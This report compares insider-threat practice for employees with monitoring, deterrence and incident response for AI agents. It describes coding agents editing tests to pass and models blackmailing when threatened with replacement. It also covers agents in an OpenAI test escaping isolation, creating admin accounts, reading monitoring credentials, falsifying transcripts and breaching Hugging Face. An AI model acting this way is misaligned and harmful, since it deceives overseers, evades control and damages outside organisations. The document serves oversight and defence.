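| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% |
| Prompts and output with consequential tool calls, from the most common agent software | 25% | 94% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% |
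| All traffic, as an additional sample | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Sampling covers more of a long run than the percentage of text sampled, because each prompt normally includes the earlier steps and one late sample can reveal much of what came before. By August, about half of the text from the common agent software was reaching the monitor that reads both prompts and output, according to ai.rud.is. After triage, researchers read about 50 runs a week by hand. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It had previously reviewed only a sample of most evaluation runs, after they finished.

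A company also has to notice when a monitor stops working. From May 2025 to April 2026, a filter meant to block dangerous biological requests was switched off for people hired by outside vendors to rate Anthropic's models. The same setting stopped the filter from recording its flags, so about 133 million exchanges produced none, according to ai.rud.is. A later search of the saved transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. Although this case involved people, the same remedy applies to agents. The company should keep a baseline for the monitor itself, so that if it usually flags 1% of traffic and one day flags nothing, someone investigates. Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, so a missing summary reveals a broken detector.

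Anthropic's largest published search followed the attacks on real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents. In August, staff found a fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

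The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. An employer can't use that as the base rate for its own agents, because the transcripts included large numbers of training and test runs and the search covered only runs with signs of internet access. An agent that deleted the wrong internal files would not have counted. The search shows that a particular serious harm can be very rare, and that a reassuring result depends heavily on searching the right logs.

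Google DeepMind found that most problems flagged in a million coding tasks came from overeager or mistaken agents, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*.

OpenAI grades unwanted agent actions by severity, and level 3 covers those that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". The security company NeuralTrust summarises a test in which OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol working on OpenAI's internal coding tasks. The model took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5 had, although OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. A company that had kept its GPT-5.5 baseline after the update would have been comparing the new model with one that took fewer of these actions.

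Level 3 includes both deleting cloud data without approval and disabling a monitoring system. An overeager agent might delete data while tidying up, but disabling monitoring could also hide whatever the agent does next. A count of level 3 actions doesn't distinguish between the two, so an analyst would still have to open each case.

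## Deterrence, incentives and reports from colleagues

A baseline can raise an alert only after an insider has started doing something unusual. Deterrence is meant to work earlier, by convincing people with access that they would probably regret misusing it.

### The chance of being caught and the penalty

Deterrence theory comes from criminology and assumes that people weigh the benefits of an offence against its drawbacks. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* (Kuo, Talley and Cheng, 2019) lists the three features of a punishment that should affect how well it deters people: how certain, severe and swift it is.

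The economist Gary Becker gave the theory a mathematical form in 1968. In a simple version, let g be the gain from an offence, p the chance of being caught and L the loss that follows. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will offend if

g > p × L

A clerk who could steal $1,000, but would lose a job worth $20,000 if caught, should be deterred by any chance of detection above 5%. By this calculation, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, and it usually costs the employer less. But people don't seem to weigh the two equally. Kuo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) which found that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, especially for white-collar offences such as fraud.

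The probability of detection, p, affects behaviour only through what the insider believes it to be. A secret monitor therefore deters nobody, however accurate it is, and a visible camera may deter people even if it isn't recording. This means a visible monitor can prevent harm that it never detects. Suppose 100 hospital employees would each look up a neighbour's medical record, and a secret monitor catches half of them. If the hospital announces the monitor and 80 of the 100 decide not to look, the monitor will catch only ten. A manager who counted cases would think the monitor had become much less useful, although violations had fallen by 80%.

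Much of the research on deterrence at work relies on what people say they intend to do, though two field studies recorded what people did. Kuo and colleagues surveyed 303 staff at a Taiwanese hospital and found that those who expected more certain or more severe punishment had stronger intentions to follow its privacy policy. But people don't always do what they intend, and earlier studies of deterrence and security policies had mixed results.

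### Warning hospital staff by email

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a randomised trial of warning emails at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. The researchers randomly selected 219 of them to be told by email that night that the hospital had identified them as opening a record with no known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

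Only 4 of the 219 warned employees (2%) did it again during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 who were not warned (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the difference came from the email alone. The email mentioned no specific penalty, but staff could presumably guess that one might follow.

Jiang and colleagues call the trial "nonrandomized" but also say they selected the employees at random, so it is unclear how they assigned employees to groups. Their description of the statistics refers to hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently a leftover from another study. Culbertson also worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. These are reasons to want a second trial, but a gap between 2% and 40% is too large to be explained by chance or a slight imbalance between the groups.

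It is less clear what the email changed. The unwarned group made 326 repeat accesses, 313 of them to the same patient's record as before. This suggests that people were following the progress of a relative or colleague rather than collecting records to steal. Some may not have realised this was forbidden, since the hospital's rules bar employees from opening even a family member's record without written authorisation. The email would have reminded them of the rule. Others may have known the rule and learned only that somebody was watching. Someone who sells records might respond to the same email by borrowing a colleague's login.

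The trial also included only people the monitor had already caught. It is good evidence that warning curious staff promptly stops them from repeating an offence, but it can't show how many others chose not to offend because they knew about the monitoring.

### Theft monitoring in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) comes closer to measuring that wider effect. It examined 392 American restaurants in five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, software that looks for theft in sales records. In the most common scheme, a server takes a customer's cash for a drink, moves the drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing, and pockets the cash. Restaurant Guard sent managers a weekly report of such cases, naming the servers.

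The chains installed the software at different times, largely according to the schedule of the installation team. For each restaurant, Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare the change after installation with the change over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting for it:

effect = change at restaurants with the software − change at restaurants without it

This removes the effect of trends that affect every restaurant, such as a busy holiday season. The vendor, NCR, also ran its detection program on older sales records, so the researchers could measure earlier thefts that managers had not known about.

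Detected theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, and drink sales by 10.5%. Pierce and colleagues checked these results by repeating the analysis 60 times for each outcome with randomly chosen installation dates. At most two of those runs produced a statistically significant effect, and the effects were all considerably smaller than the real ones.

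Few managers used the reports to fire people, because training new servers was expensive and dismissing every thief would have meant replacing much of the staff. Most managers seem to have announced the software or let word of it spread. When the researchers compared servers with their own earlier records, theft fell as much as it did for the restaurants overall. Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but most of the improvement came from people who changed their behaviour.

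The $24 fall in detected theft is an uncertain measure of how much theft stopped, because Restaurant Guard flags only blatant cases and servers who knew about it might have switched to subtler methods. The rise in revenue makes a wholesale switch unlikely, but it is about 124 times the fall in detected theft. Either the software had been missing nearly all the theft, or servers put more effort into selling once stealing became risky. Pierce and colleagues favour the second explanation, because servers earn tips on what they sell. NCR supplied all the data and had a product to promote, though the researchers found no sign that it chose the installation dates to flatter the results.

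The working paper version of *Cleaning House* concluded that misconduct is "primarily" a result of management policies rather than differences in people's ethics. The published version (2015) concludes only that ethics are not the whole explanation. The later wording is easier to defend because the study didn't measure anyone's ethics.

### When monitored employees break more rules

Monitoring can also increase misconduct. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees for *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022) and found that those who were monitored were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. Because employers with badly behaved staff may simply install more monitoring, the researchers also ran an experiment. They told half of a group of 200 employees that they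 would be under electronic surveillance, then had the whole group complete a series of tasks. Those who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat when given an opportunity.

Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility (journal version: *Stripped of agency*, 2023). Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, and the researchers argue that this made it easier for participants to ignore their own moral standards. Fair treatment reduced the effect. Monitored participants cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward.

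These findings are compatible with the restaurant study, which Thiel and colleagues acknowledge. Restaurant Guard looked for particular kinds of theft and reported the culprits to a manager. The hospital sent an email about a specific act within hours. In the experiment, surveillance was instead a general condition of the work. An insider-threat program that records every keystroke may resemble the experiment more than the restaurants, particularly if staff never see the recordings acted on. Still, people have little to lose in a laboratory task, so the field studies are better evidence about theft by employees who risk their jobs.

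### Feeling supported at work

Gardner and colleagues recommend combining ordinary deterrence with "positive deterrence", which means giving people reasons to act in the organisation's interest. Their main example is perceived organisational support, which is how much employees believe their employer values their work, cares about them and treats them fairly.

Carnegie Mellon researchers surveyed members of a group of insider-risk professionals, asking 36 questions about support at their organisations and 22 about how often insiders there misused computers. Organisations that scored higher on support had significantly less misbehaviour. But there were only 23 responses, and the direction of causation is unclear. Support may improve conduct, or an employer may become less supportive after a run of thefts. A respondent who dislikes the employer might also rate it poorly on both sets of questions.

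The researchers also rated three real incidents for the insider's sense of support, engagement with the job and connection to colleagues. Only support was low in all three cases. This finding is less persuasive because they chose incidents in which the insiders were disgruntled. Employers should treat employees decently regardless of security, but this evidence doesn't show that doing so can replace audits.

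### How fraud comes to light

Colleagues also help detect fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips revealed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Automated monitoring of transactions revealed 3%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

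The survey leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, so tips may reveal much less than 43% of all fraud.

ACFE also compared the median loss at organisations with and without each of 18 controls. Every control went with a smaller loss. These are eight of them:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
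| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% |
| Employee support programs | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

Writing a code of conduct is unlikely to halve the cost of fraud by itself. Organisations that have one probably differ in other ways from those that don't. Size can't explain much of the gap in losses, though. Only 24% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones, but median losses differed little by size.

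The rank of the thief could explain more. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and a dishonest owner is unlikely to order surprise audits. Suppose that every fraud costs one of those two amounts, that owners commit 10% of the frauds at organisations with surprise audits, and that they commit 30% at organisations without them. The average losses would then be:

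- with audits: 0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $475,000 = $92,500;
- without audits: 0.7 × $50,000 + 0.3 × $475,000 = $177,500.

The organisations with audits would lose 48% less per fraud even if the audits achieved nothing. The 10% and 30% are invented, but the example shows how a difference as large as the survey's could arise even if the control had no effect. The survey also covers only each examiner's largest recent case and, like the Carnegie Mellon collection, can't show how many frauds a control prevented.

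ACFE's survey overstates the link between fraud awareness training and tips. It reports that employees with training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had training and 29% did not. But 67% of the organisations provided such training, so about 67% of whistleblowers would have had it even if it made no difference. Adjusting for this reduces "more than twice" to about 1.2 times.

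### Whether penalties deter agents

An AI agent has no salary or reputation to protect, and a manager can't earn its loyalty, in the ordinary sense, by treating it well. The nearest things to penalties are retraining the model and withdrawing it from use. Either can stop misconduct after the company discovers it, but it works as a deterrent only if the prospect of it changes what the agent does beforehand.

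A warning also has to reach the agent that might misbehave. The hospital employees could remember the email they received, but a coding agent that starts each ticket afresh has no memory of a warning about the last one. Its other copies also won't be informed when the company withdraws one of them. The company would have to put the warning in every agent's instructions, and instructions alone restrained models poorly in Jing's tests.

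In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether a visible monitor deters coding agents from cheating. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. To pass every test, an agent had to cheat by editing the test file or writing code to satisfy the faulty test. In half of the 600 runs, they told the agent in its instructions that a human auditor would review every file change.

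The notice had no overall effect that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One model did cheat less, in 43% of runs with the notice compared with 95% without it. Two Claude models never cheated, so a warning couldn't have improved their behaviour. Such a notice may deter some models, but a company shouldn't count on it.

Ozer and Nti later got far better results with a clearer instruction. They added a sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it, and none of seven models cheated in 280 runs. Under the original instructions, a task would be accepted when all tests passed, so some of the apparent dishonesty may have been models resolving conflicting instructions poorly. The hospital email may have helped some employees for a similar reason.

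The same study suggests that asking agents what they would do, as Kuo and colleagues asked hospital staff, can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of its runs on the programming tasks.

Mentioning a penalty can make conduct worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a toner cartridge supplier for a fictional company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The models had instructions to be cost-conscious. In some runs, the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400.

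| Model | Complied, no penalty mentioned | Complied, small and unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Five other models | 100% | 100% |

Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so even a fine that was certain would only have cancelled the saving, and an unlikely one left the company better off. Becker's formula therefore predicts the violations, but it doesn't explain why most models complied every time when nobody mentioned a penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for collecting children late led more parents to arrive late, apparently because they saw it as a price. Five models didn't respond this way, so a company would have to test the model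 it uses.

The company would have paid the fine in this experiment, so the results show how agents weigh an employer's costs, not whether they avoid penalties of their own. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) studied a simulated society of AI agents in which sanctions fell on the agents themselves. Most of those sanctioned committed another crime, typically within one hour of game time. But one agent, whose assigned character was supposed to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. In its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a drawback. This is close to a case study of one agent, though it supports the paper's suggestion that deterrence depends on what an agent is instructed to want.

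None of this evidence directly tests retraining or withdrawal as an announced penalty for misconduct. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the threat of replacement was one of the pressures that led models to blackmail, so a company shouldn't assume that such a threat is harmless. A mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) implies that penalties during training can favour concealed over open misconduct when detection is imperfect.

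The software company could answer the question for its own coding agent by copying the hospital trial. On a copy of its systems, it could add a warning about withdrawal to a random half of tickets and use the action log to count how often agents read customer data they don't need. If they do this on 2% of tickets without the warning and 1% with it, about 2,300 tickets in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agent's fifty copies close that many tickets in a day.

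Deterrence still applies to the people who deploy agents. The developer who gave the coding agent a production password has a job and a reputation to protect, and would probably respond to an email about it sent soon afterwards much as the hospital staff did.

### Reports about agents

Reporting by colleagues does not depend on assumptions about what an agent wants. Developers review the coding agent's changes, support staff read its notes on tickets, and customers receive whatever it sends them. Any of them may notice something the monitoring software was not designed to catch. Anthropic's staff discovered an unlogged agent's deletions on the company's computing cluster only because jobs had disappeared.

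An agent's own account is a poor substitute for a colleague's report. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the three models that cheated noted the conflict between test and specification in their written reasoning in 95% of runs, but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. The reasoning can still help whoever investigates a report, since Okamoto and colleagues found that it mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations.

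Reporting an agent should be easier than reporting a colleague, who might lose a job or retaliate. People are more likely to stay silent because an odd action looks like an ordinary software fault. A developer who finds that the agent has opened an unrelated customer table may restart it and carry on, and the engineer who set it up may prefer to fix the problem quietly. A useful reporting channel would therefore accept reports of anything unexpected, without asking the reporter to decide whether it was a security incident. It should also be open to customers and suppliers, who together provided almost a third of the tips in ACFE's survey.

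Many reports will reach someone other than the security team. Among whistleblowers in the survey who went to a person instead of using a formal channel, 32% first told their direct supervisor. Supervisors need to know where to forward reports about agents, and a named person has to read them. If 500 employees each sent one report a week, reading them at five minutes each would take that person about eight hours a day. The company can test the arrangement by having an agent do something harmless but conspicuously odd, such as posting a note on the wrong ticket, and seeing whether a report reaches the named person.

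## From alert to response

An alert or a colleague's report is only a reason to investigate. Somebody then has to work out what happened, stop any harm and decide what to do about whoever caused it. With an employee, this can take weeks, partly because a hasty response could ruin an innocent person's career. A company can stop an AI agent in seconds if somebody knows they have the authority to do it.

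### Investigating an employee

Suppose monitoring software flags Elena, an accounts payable clerk, for copying 2,000 invoices to a removable drive. In triage, an analyst decides whether to investigate the alert further. The analyst checks whether Elena or somebody else with her password was using the account, and looks for an ordinary explanation such as a tax audit. Elena's manager could probably settle the question in a minute, but asking would reveal that Elena is under suspicion, so a careful analyst checks the records first.

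If the alert passes triage, the hub asks other departments for their records on Elena. The person in charge of each set of records may ask why the hub needs it. These requests can take days, but they prevent a single odd download from giving the hub access to all of an employee's records.

A lawyer then reviews what the investigators may do next. Whether an employer can read personal messages on a work laptop, for example, depends on the country, the contract and what the employer told staff about monitoring. The review protects Elena's privacy and also the case, because a court may refuse to hear evidence that the company obtained unlawfully.

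The interview is Elena's first chance to explain herself. Investigators have a reason to delay it until they have secured the evidence, since someone who knows about an inquiry can delete files. Elena may have a right to bring a representative. In the United States, unionised employees can ask for one at an interview they reasonably believe could lead to discipline.

The company could restrict Elena's access at any point. Doing so on the first day would stop the copying, but it would also reveal the inquiry and punish her before anyone has heard her side. Permanent decisions take longer. US government employees who lose a security clearance, for example, generally have a right to written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal. If the evidence points to a crime, the organisation refers the case to the police or the FBI and no longer controls the pace.

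People who have never handled such a case will improvise these steps unless the steps are written down. An early edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, from Carnegie Mellon's CERT, added an insider incident response plan as the last of its 16 practices.

### Four incidents in one squadron

On 13 April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, on suspicion of sharing classified documents on the chat platform Discord. He later pleaded guilty. The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions when people in his unit had noticed something wrong.

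Teixeira's job was to maintain a top secret network, which did not require him to read the intelligence on it. In July or August 2022 somebody saw him reading it. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody wrote it down. On 15 September a colleague saw him reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note. He was ordered to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he complied. On 25 October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that leaders there questioned the classification of what he was citing. On 30 January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again, although he had twice been ordered to stop.

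Supervisors wrote memos about the last three incidents but kept them within the squadron. After the fourth incident, security officials received a much milder account, without the memos. They opened no inquiry, and the arrest came 73 days later.

The Inspector General concluded that three people had understood their duty to report and deliberately had not done so. Members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". Formal discipline was also slow, because Teixeira was serving under federal orders and his unit had to coordinate any punishment with a squadron in Maryland. Some witnesses said supervisors wrote informal memos to avoid the delay.

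The fear of an overreaction had some basis, since most technicians who read things out of curiosity are presumably not leaking them. But the supervisors had only part of the evidence that a hub is meant to bring together. Teixeira's background check had turned up some negative information, but nobody had shared it with the unit, and the people who held it did not know about the sticky note.

The Inspector General estimated that proper reporting could have shortened the leaks by several months. Reporting could not have prevented them all, because the FBI believes Teixeira began posting in February 2022, months before anybody noticed what he was reading. But he apparently began posting photographs of documents only around January 2023, after three of the four incidents. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty, as CBS News reported in *Air Force watchdog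 finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

### Warnings that nobody put together

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons from security failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. Several of those failures resemble the Teixeira case.

Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombers to his colleagues before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing an officer was laborious, and the Army was short of people with his specialty. His formal evaluations were all positive. The more detailed local files did not follow officers from one post to the next, and his colleagues knew he would soon transfer and they would no longer have to deal with him. Meanwhile, two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force knew he was emailing a suspected terrorist. Neither was monitoring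 the emails, though each thought the other was.

In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had not worked for months. Guards heard the protesters hammering before dawn on a building that stored weapons-grade uranium and assumed it was construction work. The protesters were outsiders, but guards who had stopped believing their alarms would have been no better at catching an insider.

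Investigators also have to keep an inquiry secret from its subject. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. A coding agent that reads every ticket could come across the one about its own investigation.

Bunn and Sagan's guide is good evidence of how people fail to act on a warning. In each of these cases, somebody had the relevant fact and a plausible reason not to act on it. Like the Carnegie Mellon collection, the guide can't show how often a warning sign is harmless.

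### Three alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems during an OpenAI test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The detailed chronology OpenAI published shows how many chances people had to intervene.

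| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled July's incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
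| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service, and responders found signs of a takeover | Took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests, and connected them to the intrusion on 20 July |

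By 27 June the responders already knew that agents were using a message board. A test of hacking skill is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed like a sign that the test was working as intended. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers exactly two weeks later.

OpenAI's response on 5 July was competent as a repair. The company preserved the service's storage before rebuilding the service and told the supplier about the flaw. But the agents had internet access again the day after testing resumed. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the repair did not know about the message board, which the team had seen in May and the responders had seen in June.

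Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the compromise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the intruders' last action to 13 July, after the security team cut their network access. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. That discovery came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended and concerned activity on OpenAI's systems.

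OpenAI learned almost by accident that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July its investigators found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Attribution therefore took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and about one day from OpenAI's own alert.

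All three of OpenAI's alerts fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and the intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The account of who knew what inside OpenAI comes mainly from the company itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside its scope.

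### Pausing before the facts are in

OpenAI has since connected its monitors to a system that pages staff at any hour. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to halt all runs of a given kind at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. New procedures will define which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who can stop a run or approve resuming it.

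OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is likely, but the test favors the monitors because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the same incident. The 27 June alert came much earlier than that and changed nothing. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important reform, since it specifies what responders should do when they are unsure.

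The case for such a rule rests on the low cost of a pause. Let p be the chance that an alert is genuine, H the harm from letting a harmful run continue, and C the cost of pausing. Pausing is worthwhile if

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose half an hour's pause costs the software company $200 in delayed work, and a harmful run of its coding agent would cost $100,000. The company should then pause the agent whenever an alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being genuine. Even the unsorted alerts in the earlier example, of which 0.9% were genuine, would justify a pause. If wrongly suspending Elena cost $20,000, the threshold for her would be 20%, without counting the harm to Elena herself.

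These amounts are invented. At that rate, a thousand pauses a day would cost $200,000, so the company would still want to sort its alerts first.

### The same mistakes at a different speed

Like the squadron's memos, OpenAI's late-May observation did not reach the right people. Both organizations also mistook a local fix for a solution. Teixeira kept reading intelligence despite an order to shred a note, and the agents kept looking for another way out after a service was rebuilt. Responders at OpenAI and guards at Y-12 also had innocent explanations available, a hacking test at OpenAI and construction work at Y-12.

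The agents left far less time to correct these mistakes than Teixeira did. Seven months passed between his sticky note and his arrest. According to Willison, the agents went from first getting into Hugging Face to administrator control of several computer clusters in under 13 hours. The average company in the Trellix survey takes seven hours to detect an incident and eight to respond, so it would have been too late, and a process that waits for a lawyer and an interview would hardly have begun.

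Shared infrastructure made the agents harder to isolate. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Removing Teixeira's access would have ended his leaks, but stopping one agent would have left the rest with everything it had posted. Many of OpenAI's test runs also used the same credential for the internal service, which makes it harder to tell from that service's records which agent did what.

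Hugging Face did not know who was running the intruders, even though it could reconstruct more than 17,000 of their actions. Teixeira's colleagues, by contrast, knew his name and his supervisor. Responsibility was also unclear within OpenAI, where the activity did not fit neatly into either safety or security. The company now plans to specify who must respond when a model misbehaves.

### Stopping an agent

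If the software company's log shows its coding agent copying 300 customer records into a file while working on a ticket about the colour of a button, the company should first pause the agent. It should preferably do this by blocking the agent's tool calls at the gateway, because shutting down the program could erase working memory that investigators need. The company should also pause the other 49 copies, which use the same model and prompt, until it knows whether the cause lay in this one ticket. If a copy is halfway through changing a database, somebody has to decide whether it is safer to let it finish or to stop it there.

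The next job is to revoke the agent's credentials. Just-in-time access would leave fewer to find. The coding agent has a repository key and a database password, but it may also have read other passwords or created accounts. At OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. The company running the coding agent therefore has to replace every secret the agent could reach. If the agent was using an engineer's token, revoking it will also interrupt the engineer's work.

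Investigators then look for other copies of the agent and for tasks it delegated. The agent may have started another agent, scheduled a job, or left an instruction in a ticket that a support agent will read later. An incomplete inventory makes this search unreliable. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, then found another, little-used version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

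Before anyone rebuilds a system, the company should copy the action log, the ticket, the prompt and the model's version number to storage that no agent can alter. OpenAI's rebuild in July wiped the message board, but responders had preserved the storage. A log can also be wrong or incomplete, so investigators should compare it with records kept by the systems the agent used, such as a database's list of queries. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, and that some activity was missing from the data.

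The volume of these records is also a problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face used language models to analyse its intruders' actions in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, which it ran on its own computers. It recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

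### What a company can undo

An agent's changes are easiest to reverse in code, because the repository keeps earlier versions. Changes to a database are harder to reverse. Suppose the agent altered 200 customer records in the morning, and staff edited 30 of them before anybody noticed. Restoring last night's backup would erase the staff's work along with the agent's. If the log includes the old values, the company can restore 170 records automatically and have a person review the other 30.

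Some effects remain even after a good repair.

| What the agent did | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the company's code | Restore the earlier version | Damage done while the new code was running |
| Deleted records | Restore a backup | Loss of everything entered since the backup |
| Revealed a password | Replace it | Whatever somebody did with it first |
| Published customers' addresses | Take the page down | Other people's copies |
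| Sent a customer wrong advice | Send a correction | Decisions the customer has already made |

Disclosure is the hardest harm to reverse. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not undo the agents' downloads of four private code repositories. Some disclosed data, such as a customer's date of birth, can't be replaced.

Bunn and Sagan warn that organisations prefer preventing incidents to preparing for them. In 2010 a Japanese prefecture planned a drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The regulator advised that this would alarm residents, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. The Fukushima disaster happened the following year. The software company could run a more useful drill by revoking its coding agent's credentials on a normal working day, timing how long it takes, and seeing what else stops working.

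### Model, instructions or permissions

To find the cause, the company can replay the ticket many times on a copy of its systems. Suppose the agent copies customer records in 24 of 200 runs. A clearer prompt reduces that to 2, while a different model with the old prompt still does it in 22. The prompt is then more likely to be the cause than the model.

Removing the database permission would reduce the number to zero whatever the cause, so it wouldn't show whether the model or the prompt was at fault. But if the agent can close the ticket without that access, the company should remove the permission even after fixing the prompt.

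An incident may have more than one cause. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The tasks also mattered. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating, which suggests that the model contributed too.

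A company that buys its model from a supplier can't investigate how the model was trained. METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Until that is normal, a customer can fix its own prompts and permissions, report the model's behaviour to the supplier, or choose another model.

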